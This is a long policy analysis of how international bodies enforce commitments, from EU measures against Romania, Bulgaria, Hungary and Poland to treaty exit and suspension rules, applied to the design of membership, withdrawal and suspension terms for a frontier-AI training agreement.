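Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU in January 2007 with judicial and anti-corruption reforms unfinished. The EU created the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism instead of delaying their entry. The mechanism set four benchmarks for Romania and six for Bulgaria, and the Commission reported on both countries' progress once or twice a year.

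The mechanism carried no fines. Its reports had more influence when other governments linked them to something the two countries wanted. In 2011 the Netherlands, citing corruption, blocked both from the Schengen area, where people cross borders without passport checks. A year later Romania's government tried to remove the president and weaken the constitutional court. The Commission responded with a list of demands, and the government gave way on several.

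Romania's anti-corruption prosecutors won convictions against ministers and a former prime minister, while Bulgaria convicted few senior figures. The European Commission monitored both countries in much the same way, so the difference probably owed more to Romania's prosecutors than to the Commission's reports. Even Romania's gains were fragile. In 2017 a new government tried to decriminalize some abuses of office, and mass protests did more than the Commission to stop it.

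The Commission closed the mechanism in September 2023. The mechanism had given local reformers useful evidence, but withholding Schengen access was a poor substitute for a penalty. The two countries could lose years of access over problems that had little to do with border control, and they could not tell which improvement would be enough.

### Why Article 7 never reached a penalty

Article 7 of the EU treaty lets members suspend a state's voting rights for a serious and persistent breach of the EU's values. Four fifths of the governments can declare a clear risk of such a breach, but all except the accused state's must agree that the breach exists before they can impose a penalty.

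The Commission began the Article 7 procedure against Poland in 2017, and the European Parliament began it against Hungary in 2018. Poland and Hungary each promised to protect the other, which was enough to rule out a penalty. EU governments held hearings but never voted on whether there was a clear risk. In *Brussels poised to step up action on Hungary* (2012), Hugo Brady of the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, had already called Article 7 "a tool to intimidate but never to be used", because governments feared they might be its next targets.

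The EU ended its case against Poland in 2024, after a coalition led by Donald Tusk had replaced Law and Justice. The case against Hungary was still open in September 2026, although the EPP Group, the largest in the European Parliament, argues for closing it in *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary*. Genovese (2026) reports in *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary* that closing it would take two thirds of the Parliament, or 480 of its 719 members, and expects a decision in early 2027. One item on the Parliament's checklist is a law restricting children's access to material about homosexuality, which Hungary's new government had not repealed by September.

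### Withholding money from Hungary and Poland

A regulation adopted in December 2020 lets the EU suspend payments when breaches of the rule of law threaten its budget. A suspension needs only a qualified majority (at least 55% of governments, representing at least 65% of the population), so one friendly government can't block it. Hungary and Poland challenged the regulation in court and lost in February 2022. The EU has used it only against Hungary, but has also withheld money from both countries under the rules of individual funds.

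| State | Money held back or taken | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungary | €6.3 billion suspended under the 2020 regulation in December 2022 | About €2.1 billion lapsed; the EU released the other €4.2 billion in 2026 |
| Hungary | €10.2 billion in regional funds, over the courts | Released in December 2023 |
| Hungary | About €10 billion from the pandemic recovery fund | Made available in May 2026, subject to agreed reforms and investments |
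| Hungary | €2.2 billion in other regional funds | Available if Hungary completes further reforms |
| Poland | Up to €137 billion in recovery and regional funds | Cleared in February 2024 |
| Poland | More than €500 million in court fines, 2021–23 | Deducted from Poland's EU payments |

The three sums for 2026 come from bne IntelliNews' *Hungary reaches historic political deal with EC on unlocking €16.4bn* and total €16.4 billion, roughly 8% of Hungary's annual output. Péter Magyar, who succeeded Orbán as prime minister, agreed the deal with the Commission on 29 May, within weeks of taking office. The recovery fund was about to expire, and Euronews (2026) reported that Hungary would lose €10.4 billion without an agreement by the end of August.

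That deadline put pressure on both sides, because the Commission didn't want to punish a new government for its predecessor's conduct. Much of the money still depended on new laws, as Daniel Freund, a German member of the European Parliament, stressed in *EU and Hungary Strike Agreement* (2026). Hungary's government has since said it met every condition for the recovery money.

The EU used money to win some concessions from the previous Polish and Hungarian governments. Poland abolished a disciplinary chamber for judges in 2022, and Hungary passed a judicial reform in 2023. But neither government gave up control of what mattered most to it, and both countries received most of the money only after voters had replaced their leaders. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier's account would predict this, since no plausible sum could compensate Orbán for a reform that might remove him from power.

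Freezing the funds may still have influenced the elections. Magyar promised voters he would get the money released, and Tusk had made a similar promise in Poland. But Hungary also had a stagnant economy and a series of corruption scandals, so the effect of the freeze is hard to isolate.

Another weakness is that a member may be able to regain its benefits without reforming if it can block something the others urgently want. In December 2023, the Commission released the €10.2 billion a day before a summit on opening membership talks with Ukraine. Orbán had threatened to veto the talks, but he left the room while the other leaders approved them. The Commission said that Hungary had met the conditions for the money. The European Parliament suspected a bargain and went to court.

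### Safeguards for the next members

The EU now wants stronger tools written into each newcomer's accession treaty. According to European Western Balkans (2026), Croatia's treaty had three safeguard clauses, covering the economy, the internal market, and justice and home affairs. If a problem arose in one of these areas, the EU could suspend the rights connected with it. In earlier enlargements, such clauses lasted three years after entry, according to the Italian research institute CeSPI.

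The EU threatened to penalize Croatia almost immediately after it joined in July 2013. Three days before joining, Croatia had changed its law to prevent the extradition of people suspected of older crimes, among them a former spy chief wanted in Germany. The Commission prepared to freeze about €80 million meant for border controls. Croatia then amended the law with effect from January 2014 and extradited the suspect that month. The demand was precise, the penalty was modest, and compliance did not threaten the government's survival.

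Plans for the next accession treaties go further. In June 2026 Kyiv Post reported that France and Germany backed limits, lasting more than 15 years, on newcomers' vetoes over budgets, security and foreign policy. On 6 October the Commission proposed longer safeguards for particular policy areas and, for the most serious backsliding, suspending a state's votes in the Council, where ministers adopt EU laws. The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026) summarizes the package.

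In late October, governments were still divided over a 15-year probation, according to Euronews' *EU begins talks on tougher safeguards for newcomers* (2026). By 19 November, their ambassadors broadly supported basing Montenegro's treaty on a ten-year probation, during which its voting rights could be suspended for serious breaches (Euronews, *EU moves towards 10-year probation period for new members*, 2026). The members still have to agree on the final text and ratify it. Montenegro cannot negotiate this part of its treaty, according to Euronews' *EU candidates will not have a say on anti-Orbán safeguards* (2026).

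A ten-year probation may be too short. Poland and Hungary joined the EU in May 2004, so it would have ended about 18 months before Law and Justice took office in Poland and covered only the first four years of Orbán's rule in Hungary. A fifteen-year probation, ending in May 2019, would have covered much of the damage in both countries. The number of governments that must agree to suspend a member's vote also matters. If the treaty requires unanimity, two backsliding members could protect each other, as Hungary and Poland did.

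Montenegro's ambassador to the EU accepts safeguards in principle but wants the members to agree on objective criteria before entry. The ambassador warns in Euronews' *Safeguards for new EU members need objective criteria, Montenegro's ambassador says* (2026) that restricting votes in advance could create a second-class membership. Marta Kos, the EU's enlargement commissioner, says that safeguards "must bite hard" on backsliding but should not create two tiers, according to European Western Balkans' *Safeguards against backsliding* (2026). Suspending a member's vote after a proven breach fits the aim of avoiding two tiers better than withholding the vote from the start. Still, Hungary could backslide again after the new treaties take effect and face only Article 7 and the loss of money.

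Candidates may accept this inequality because it could let them join sooner. The Montenegrin ambassador expects safeguards to ease ratification in skeptical member states. Subotić (2026), in *Towards a New Generation of Safeguard Clauses*, similarly argues that members can admit states without undue delay if they can still restrain those states afterwards. The European Policy Centre's *Safeguards and post-accession conditionality for Montenegro* recommends a range of small, reversible measures, such as suspending the recognition of particular decisions or access to particular programs, and Croatia's case supports that approach.

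### Gradual access for Ukraine, Moldova and the Balkans

The EU also gives candidates some benefits before they join. Ukraine and Moldova entered its mobile roaming area in January 2026, and several Balkan states have joined its system for euro payments. A growth plan offers the western Balkans up to €6 billion for 2024–27, and a separate fund offers Ukraine up to €50 billion over the same years. Both pay in installments as governments complete agreed reforms.

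In 2025 Ukraine completed 13 of the 16 reforms due for one installment, and the EU paid about €3 billion of a possible €4.5 billion. Ukraine could earn the rest by finishing the remaining reforms later. Because the EU could cut the payment in proportion to the shortfall, it did not have to choose between paying in full and withholding the whole installment from a country at war.

The Commission's November package proposed accession roadmaps for Albania, Montenegro, Moldova and Ukraine, according to The New Union Post's *2026 Enlargement Package is one of the most ambitious ever* (2026). The Commission also suggests majority votes on intermediate steps, so that a single government cannot hold up a candidate halfway. Institut für Europäische Politik's *A Europe that acts* (2026) supports this and would keep unanimity for the start and end of the process. The change would raise p₁ in the formula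 above by making reform more likely to lead to entry, though a member could still block the final vote.

Some of the planned limits are meant to protect existing members' farmers and budgets. The Commission wants to restrict farm payments to Ukraine and market access for its sensitive agricultural products. These restrictions would give Ukraine no reason to keep its courts independent unless the EU eased them in return for good conduct.

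### Benefits that members can stop

A member will keep an unwelcome promise as long as

q × R > G

where R is the value of the benefits it has yet to receive, q is the chance that the others would really stop them, and G is what its government would gain by breaking the promise. If the member receives everything on entry, R is zero.

Suppose the benefits are worth 100 in total, the members pay them in ten equal yearly installments, and a government would gain 30 by breaking its promise. If there is a 50% chance that the members would then stop paying, the government's expected loss from breaking its promise starts at 50 and falls by 5 with each payment. After the fourth payment it is 30, which no longer deters the government, although six payments remain. With a 90% chance, the threat deters the government until the seventh payment. A benefit that continues for as long as the state complies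 would not run out in this way.

The voting rule strongly affects q, which was close to zero under Article 7 and much higher under the 2020 regulation, which a single ally could not block. The members' alternatives matter too, as the bargaining over Ukraine showed.

If members of an AI agreement supply a state with chips in installments, they can withhold only the chips they have not yet delivered. A state that receives 10,000 H100s a year has 30,000 after three years. On the assumptions of Scher and colleagues, those could carry out 10^24 operations in about nine hours. Canceling the fourth shipment would punish a violation, but the state could use the chips it already has to commit another. The threat of cancellation would also be weak if the state could buy chips elsewhere or make its own.

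Members could instead rent out computing power from data centers on their own territory and cut it off within minutes. That would give them much more control, which might make a latecomer hesitate to depend on the rented computing power. The latecomer would reasonably want to know in advance which violations could lead to a cutoff and who would decide.

The same distinction applies to AI models. If a state uses a model through a company's servers, the company can close the account, but if the state receives the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it can copy them and keep using them. Even a state that loses access to the servers can train another model on the answers it has collected.

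Members cannot take back knowledge they have shared, but some of it quickly goes out of date. AI is advancing so fast that last year's test results may be of little use for judging the newest models. A state that depends on fresh results therefore has a reason to stay in good standing, even though it keeps the old ones. Members should not withhold urgent warnings as leverage, because an accident in the excluded state could harm them as well.

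Other knowledge stays useful for years. A state that learns how inspectors search for hidden data centers can use this to evade them long after its last chip delivery, and a more efficient training method would let it do more with the chips it already has. No later penalty would undo either disclosure, so members would have to decide whether they trust the state before they share such knowledge.

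## Writing rules for suspension, demotion and withdrawal

Withholding benefits will not always bring a member back into compliance, and some members will want to leave no matter what the others offer. If the drafters write no rules for these situations, the default rules of general treaty law apply, and those would suit a frontier AI agreement badly.

### The default law on breach and exit

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets parties respond to a "material breach", which means rejecting the treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its purpose. The other parties can unanimously agree to suspend or end the treaty, either for the violator alone or for everyone. A party especially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If the breach radically changes every party's position, any party except the violator can suspend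 its own obligations.

A training limit would probably fall under this last rule, because one state's large training run could endanger or overtake everyone else. After one state's violation, each of the other members could lawfully start training too. Suspending the treaty for the violator alone would hardly be better. That remedy makes sense in trade, where the violator loses its partners' tariff cuts, but here it would release the violator from its duties to the others, including the duties to limit training and to admit inspectors.

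The procedure is also slow. A party that invokes a breach must normally give the others at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency, but a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could break the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues in 12 days. A state that knows of a breach but carries on as before may also lose the right to invoke it.

If a treaty has no exit clause, a party can leave only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. It must then give 12 months' notice. Lawyers disagree about which treaties imply such a right. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) recounts that in 1963 Humphrey Waldock proposed a list to the International Law Commission that would have let states leave agreements on technical cooperation but not treaties on disarmament. The commission was divided over the list and settled on the vaguer rule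 described above. By Waldock's reasoning, a state could leave an agreement to exchange incident reports but not a training ban.

Some states leave even when they have no legal right to. The Soviet Union and several allies left the World Health Organization around 1950, although its constitution had no exit clause. They returned within a few years, and both sides agreed to treat this as a temporary absence. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) suggests that barring withdrawal may therefore be a poor way to promote cooperation.

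A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving. Finke thinks the most likely example in AI is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But the Vienna Convention covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and anyone drafting an AI agreement would foresee this one. A state that wants the option to leave for this reason needs a clause that allows it.

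### What treaties add

Most treaties add rules of their own, as these examples show:

| Rule | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Loss of a vote | A UN member that is two years behind on its dues normally loses its vote in the General Assembly |
| Suspension of rights | Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can restrict the rights of a member that fails to correct a violation |
| Expulsion | The UN can expel a persistent violator if the Security Council recommends it, but has never done so |
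| Notice before leaving | Three months under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, two years under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 |
| Minimum stay | Parties to the Paris Agreement could not give notice during its first three years, and must give a year's notice |
| No exit during a crisis | A state at war cannot leave the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons until the conflict ends |
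| Duties that survive exit | Many investment treaties protect existing investments for 10 to 20 years after they end, as Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, points out |

A long wait can outlast the government that wanted to leave. President Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but it could not leave until 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost the presidential election. The next president rejoined, so the United States was out for only 107 days. Trump gave notice again soon after returning to office in 2025, and that withdrawal took effect a year later.

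Under the Vienna Convention, leaving a treaty normally ends only a state's future duties, so the state is still responsible for its earlier violations. It can cancel its notice of withdrawal any time before it takes effect. An AI agreement should also require former members to keep what they learned about its inspections secret for many years.

### How often states leave, and how often others suspend them

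Two political scientists, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, report 488 exits between 1914 and 2022. They searched news reports and archives covering 534 organizations and 198 countries. Their count includes only organizations with a founding treaty, a secretariat and at least three members, so it leaves out withdrawals from treaties that have no secretariat. They give a fuller breakdown in Good Authority, a political science publication:

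| | Withdrawals | Suspensions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 387 | 101 |
| Common causes | Policy differences with other members, declining power | Coups, unfair elections and other political backsliding (almost 70%) |
| Share of states that later returned | About half | Almost 80% |

Withdrawals are rare. There are three or four a year across all 534 organizations, and 444 of them have never had one. States in decline may leave because they expect their bargaining position to get worse. About two thirds of withdrawals were attempts to negotiate change, and by some counts states carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave. Many states that leave later return. The United States is due to leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, for the third time on 31 December 2026.

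Populist governments were no more likely than others to leave, and organizations with more authority did not lose more members. The second finding is mildly encouraging for a strict AI agreement, but states that dislike strong enforcement may never have joined such organizations, which would make the finding less encouraging.

Organizations sometimes readmit a suspended state that has made only some of the required changes, so the return rate doesn't show how many states reformed. Other suspended states leave. The West African bloc ECOWAS suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger after military coups, and all three left in January 2025. ECOWAS had also imposed sanctions on Mali and Niger and threatened to use force in Niger, so suspension may not have been the main reason they left.

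Organizations were less likely to suspend states with large economies, oil or an alliance with a regional power. In an AI agreement, the states with the most chips would probably be the hardest to suspend.

von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, also studied what happens to the organizations. They found no general link between withdrawal and collapse, but an organization was more likely to die after founding members left. This may partly be because founders leave organizations that are already failing. Departures by powerful states also make it more likely that others will follow. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left by 2017. An agreement founded by the United States and China would be exposed to both dangers if either left.

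### Russia's exclusion from the Council of Europe

In April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly suspended the voting rights of its Russian delegation. Russia boycotted the assembly and in 2017 stopped paying its dues. The assembly restored the delegation's rights in June 2019, although Russia still held Crimea.

The governments acted faster in 2022. On 25 February, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they suspended Russia's right to take part in the Council's main bodies. On 15 March, Russia gave notice of its withdrawal, which would have taken effect at the end of the year, but the other governments expelled it the next day.

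Russia remained a party to the European Convention on Human Rights until 16 September 2022. People in Russia can no longer bring cases to the European Court of Human Rights over anything their government has done since then. The court can still judge what Russia did before that date, and Russia's duties for that conduct survived its exclusion. But Russia passed a law in June 2022 to stop enforcing the court's new judgments, and the court has no practical way to enforce them.

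### North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea gave notice of its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, after the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected nuclear sites. It suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before the three-month notice period ended. It expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of December 2002. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

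North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. They acknowledge that the sanctions did not stop the program. Many parties still don't recognize North Korea's withdrawal, as Finke notes, but their refusal to recognize it has not given inspectors lasting access.

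An AI agreement could require every new withdrawal notice to run for the full notice period. This would prevent a state from counting time from an earlier, suspended notice, as North Korea did when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. The agreement should also state that inspectors keep full access throughout the notice period. North Korea took almost four years to go from withdrawal to its first nuclear test, whereas a state with 100,000 H100s could exceed the proposed training limit in about three hours.

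### The American withdrawals announced in January 2026

On 7 January 2026, Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the UN. Only six are formal intergovernmental organizations by Good Authority's definition. Leaving six would still be a record for one year, since the United States had previously left 18 such organizations in total and never more than two in a year. Some of the other bodies, such as the UN University, have no member states, so the United States has no membership to give up.

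The list also includes the UN's climate convention, which requires a year's notice, so the United States cannot leave it before January 2027. It is unclear how many of the other withdrawals have taken effect. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas expect the affected bodies to have trouble replacing American money and expertise, but think the remaining members may find it easier to agree.

The United States' withdrawals did not include the UN itself, the World Bank or NATO, where it has a lot of influence. This suggests that a major power is more likely to stay in an AI agreement that gives it a large say, but that influence could also help it block its own suspension.

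### Twelve months' notice or four?

Two proposals for limiting AI training would let a member leave if extraordinary events justified it, but on very different terms:

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | 12 months | 4 months |
| Conditions before leaving | Remove large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment from the country, or make them permanently unusable | No removal of hardware |
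| Danger it addresses | A former member builds dangerous AI | An outsider overtakes the members |

Scher and colleagues want the remaining members to be sure that a state that leaves cannot train or deploy dangerous systems. If it tried, it would face sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military action.

Finke starts with an outsider that has enough chips to match the leading members and is beginning to build a data center. The fastest construction so far took about four months, so a member that gives notice when building begins would be free to train when the outsider is ready. But if the member discovers the site two months late, the outsider gets a two-month head start.

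Four months is shorter than most notice periods in the 86 agreements covered by *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), at the 28th percentile, but AI is moving much faster than the subjects of most treaties. At METR's current estimate, AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months, which makes them about ten times longer after a year. A member that had to wait a year to withdraw could fall far behind an outsider advancing at that pace.

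The four-month rule is much less useful to the members that stay. A departing state with 100,000 H100s could keep them and start a prohibited run as soon as its notice expired. The others would have four months to persuade it to stay or to prepare to race it.

Whether a state would accept the stricter terms depends on how many chips it has. Giving up eight H100s would cost about $240,000 at 2025 prices, while giving up 100,000 would cost about $3 billion and shut down any services running on them. The United States and China would have to give up most of their AI industries. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties.

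A major power might sign anyway, expecting that nobody could make it hand over its chips. The conditions would be more credible if other members could disable the hardware themselves. Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches, chips that need regular approval from several states, and data centers in third countries. The first two need secure technology that isn't ready, but members could already put data centers in third countries.

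States would probably accept Finke's terms more readily for themselves, but they might hesitate to join if a rival could leave just as easily. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI.

### How much should leaving cost?

Helfer argues in *Exiting Treaties* that an easy exit works like insurance. States can accept deeper commitments if they know they can leave when cooperation disappoints them, but they can also use the exit to take advantage of the others. A strict exit clause discourages states that aren't serious from joining. But it may also lead unhappy members to cheat in secret instead of giving notice, which would at least warn the others.

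A simple model shows the conflict. Suppose a state thinks there is a chance r that it will regret joining and leave at a cost of x. Otherwise, membership is worth B. The state joins if

(1 − r) × B > r × x

A member that could gain G by leaving to race ahead will stay only if x, its loss from leaving, is greater than G. Suppose that B is 40 and G is 60. A state that puts its chance of regret at 20% will join as long as x is less than 160, so an x of 100 would attract it and still keep it from racing. But a state that puts the chance at 50% will join only if x is less than 40, which is too little to keep it in.

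Drafters could ease this conflict by making exit easy only for a reason that others can check. If inspectors confirmed that an outsider was preparing to exceed the limit, a member could leave on four months' notice and keep its chips. A state leaving for any other reason would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large clusters. Members should first have a chance to cut off the outsider's chip supply, because otherwise one construction site could let every member leave on the easier terms.

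### How the balance changes as membership grows

As more capable states join, fewer outsiders can make a member regret joining. In the model, r falls, so states will accept a higher exit cost. Members also have more to lose by leaving, since more of the countries that supply chips or share reports belong to the agreement.

But the more members an agreement has, the more likely it is that at least one will leave. If each had an independent 1% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance of at least one departure that year would be 5% with five members and 39% with fifty. The departure of a state with few chips would matter little to a training ban, but losing one leading developer could end it.

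These changes are a reason to make exit fairly easy at first and harder later. The stricter terms have to be in the original text, because under the Vienna Convention's default rule an amendment does not bind a party that rejects it. The notice period could be four months at first and rise to twelve once members hold 90% of the world's AI computing capacity.

A treaty also normally stays in force if its membership falls below the number it needed to take effect. If a state with 15% of computing capacity left, the remaining members would still have to obey the training limit even though they no longer held 90% of capacity. Drafters may want to let those members vote on whether to continue.

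### Who should decide on suspension?

Requiring all the other members to agree lets one ally protect a violator, as happened under Article 7 of the EU treaty. A two-thirds majority that excludes the accused state would be safer. In an agreement with 30 members, suspending a state would take 20 of the other 29 votes, and blocking the suspension would take 10.

This doesn't work if the United States and China are the only members, or if both must approve every major decision. Excluding the accused state from the vote would make its main rival the only judge, while including it would let it veto its own punishment. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a council that initially consists of these two states decides whether a member has violated the agreement. The responses the draft lists include extra monitoring, loss of hardware and sanctions, but not suspension of a member's rights.

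Some penalties should apply automatically. If a state refuses access to a suspected site for more than 24 hours or fails to declare a data center, chip deliveries could stop until it complies. Independent inspectors would confirm the facts, and members would vote only on less clear cases, such as whether a company deliberately understated the size of a training run. Automatic penalties would make it harder for powerful states to escape punishment, so those states may object to them.

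### Keeping inspectors in place

Demotion can be useful because it takes away some of a member's rights but leaves its duties in force. In April 2021, after inspectors concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's vote and its right to hold office. Syria still had to declare its weapons and admit inspectors.

Bashar al-Assad's government went on obstructing the inspectors, so demotion did not make it comply. But Syria was still a party to the treaty when Assad fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let inspectors return within months. If Syria had been outside the treaty, its new government would have had to rejoin before it had any obligations to the inspectors.

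A demoted member of an AI agreement could lose its vote, its supply of new chips and its access to sensitive reports. It would still have to obey the training limit and admit inspectors, perhaps more often than before. Expulsion would end both duties unless the treaty kept them in force, and even then the expelled state might not let inspectors in.

A demoted state may decide to leave, as the three West African states did. The treaty could extend the notice period for withdrawal until inspectors finish any open investigation, much as a state at war cannot leave the nuclear weapons ban. The treaty should also list the conditions a demoted state must meet to regain its rights, and members should restore them only after inspectors confirm that it has met those conditions.

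Expulsion makes more sense for an exchange of incident reports, because there are no inspectors to lose. If a member passes confidential reports to its hackers, the others can exclude it and still send it urgent warnings.

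## Drafting membership terms for a frontier-AI agreement

As of early December 2026, no binding agreement limits frontier AI, and no government has announced that it is negotiating one. The United States and China have agreed to talk, to warn each other about AI incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions. A training limit with membership terms would go much further, and Trump spoke against global rules on AI in November.

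### What the United States and China have agreed

During Xi's state visit to the United States in September, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), scheduled the next exchange for November. Neither side appears to have announced whether that exchange took place. The American name, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

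The incident channel was still being set up in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would let the United States and China promptly warn each other about serious incidents, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to EconoTimes, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human was involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

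The dispute between the US and China over chips is getting worse. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centers. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, counts export controls among the big disagreements the meeting left unresolved. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

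### Does the leading draft say how a state can join?

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant for worldwide membership, but none of its fifteen articles covers accession, including who may apply, who decides and what an applicant must show. If the negotiators didn't add such terms and nothing else settled the question, the default rule of treaty law would require every existing party to agree to each new member.

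The gap also affects the deadline for declaring chip clusters, which is 120 days after the agreement enters into force. A state that joined two years later would have missed the deadline before it became a member. If the 120 days ran from its own entry instead, it could keep undeclared clusters for four months as a member. The draft is only an example, and a few sentences would fix this, but someone has to choose which rule applies to states that join later.

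The draft is clearer about who would govern. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, sets policy, appoints the head of the technical body and approves inspections requested by a party that suspects a violation. It decides by consensus. The council can expand, and it can invite other parties to join its debates and see sensitive information, but not to vote.

The council also controls amendments. It must send each proposal to all parties with an explanation, but the amendment takes effect once the council's members agree. Other parties can recommend changes, which the council need not adopt, and attend a review conference every three years. A latecomer could therefore be bound by a rule it had opposed. It could leave only by giving a year's notice and surrendering its large clusters.

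Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can act quickly. Acting quickly becomes harder as the council grows, because each new member can veto tighter limits as well as looser ones. The head of the technical body can tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days without the council's approval. Letting a majority tighten limits, as suggested earlier, would prevent a single member from blocking them, but the United States and China would each have to accept being outvoted.

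Parties would deny AI chips to states outside the agreement. Members could normally buy chips from one another, subject to tracking, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of the council, which would decide partly on the risk that the buyer might later withdraw. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare that it considers itself bound and undergo inspections, so that it could take part without anyone recognizing it as a state.

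### A staged route, with others joining along the way

An appendix to the draft describes six stages from today's situation to a full agreement and beyond. Scher and colleagues call it a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend it as a plan. The last column compares it with what the two governments have announced so far:

| Stage | United States and China | Other states | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
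| 1 | Leaders declare some uses of AI off limits and promise not to strike first with AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Begin talks; some may share information | An understanding on military decisions, but no announced promise on cyberattacks |
| 2 | Open secure channels, exchange confidential data on powerful systems, and give notice of large training runs | Voluntarily declare data centers and large models | An agreed incident channel, but no announced exchange of data |
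| 3 | Lead negotiations on a training ban and test ways to verify it | Make safety commitments and help pay for research | Not begun |
| 4 | Put the agreement into effect | Do the same | Not begun |
| 5 and 6 | Solve the safety problems, then develop superintelligence | Contribute research and carry out the solutions | Not begun |

The plan has no dates and no test for moving from one stage to the next, so the governments could set up a hotline and go no further. It also calls for other states to disclose their data centers in the second stage, before they are assured a say in the limits negotiated in the third.

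Still, the second stage suggests a useful way to recruit members. The two leaders would first develop their disclosures with each other, and other countries could then join using the same reporting forms. The new incident channel could grow the same way. Neither government has announced a route for third countries, but adding them would take little effort and would not require settling the dispute over chips first.

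### Certification, or a partnership without the leaders

Haydn Belfield (2025) proposes four institutions that rely on control of computing power. States would regulate frontier AI nationally, and an international agency would help harmonize and monitor that regulation. A separate agreement would bar exports of advanced chips to states without certified regulation. The United States and its allies would train frontier AI through a joint public-private partnership.

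Belfield's chip agreement has a clearer entry requirement than the draft by Scher and colleagues, because a state would know that it needs a certified regulator to buy chips. The agreement resembles the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues, and under either one it would be hard to persuade rivals to trust each other's regulators. The allied partnership makes this harder, because China would be asked to accept controls on chips while the United States and its allies trained the most advanced models together.

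*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), an Oxford proposal, outlines a partnership among countries that cannot match either leader alone. They would pool computing power, talent and money to develop advanced AI together. The partnership would attract members by offering a share in something they could not build separately, a more immediate benefit than protection from a future danger.

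A group of countries that already shared data centers and security rules could help or hinder a training limit. Its members could join a wider agreement together, with more influence over the terms than each would have separately. But if the group became a third frontier developer, it would also have to be persuaded to accept a limit, and a halt by the two leaders alone might not hold for as long. The partners could reduce this risk by committing in their founding text to accept a verified limit if both leaders do.

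### The case that others would follow

Scher and colleagues' organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in a separate essay that the agreement could work without every country because very few companies can make advanced chips. American companies design most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the processors, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of an essential machine. Three Korean and American companies dominate the supply of fast memory. If these countries and China all joined, an outsider could hardly produce competitive chips, and its existing ones would wear out or become obsolete.

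MIRI's proposal would reward states for joining. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones with money and technical advice. The founders would bear most of the cost of monitoring early on, when more countries are still outside the agreement and need watching.

States that stayed out would lose access to chips and raw materials for the AI supply chain, and members would ban imports of their AI services. If this was not enough, members could impose visa bans and the same measures that states could face under the draft for leaving, which range from sanctions to military force. MIRI expects most countries with many advanced chips to depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both, and therefore to give in.

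MIRI's historical examples are less encouraging than it suggests. It cites sanctions on North Korea and sabotage of Iran's nuclear program, but neither case shows penalties bringing an outsider into a treaty. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, and Iran was already a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. MIRI hopes for at least as much participation as that treaty has. It has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. Three similar exceptions would defeat a training limit.

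### Could penalties create a rival bloc?

Countries cut off from chips may cooperate to make their own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that joining the agreement costs a state 50, penalties for staying out cost it 80, and an independent chip supply costs 200 but frees its owners from the penalties. A lone holdout would join. Three holdouts would also join, because sharing the cost of a chip supply would still leave each paying about 67. Five holdouts would pay only 40 each, so they would form a rival bloc instead.

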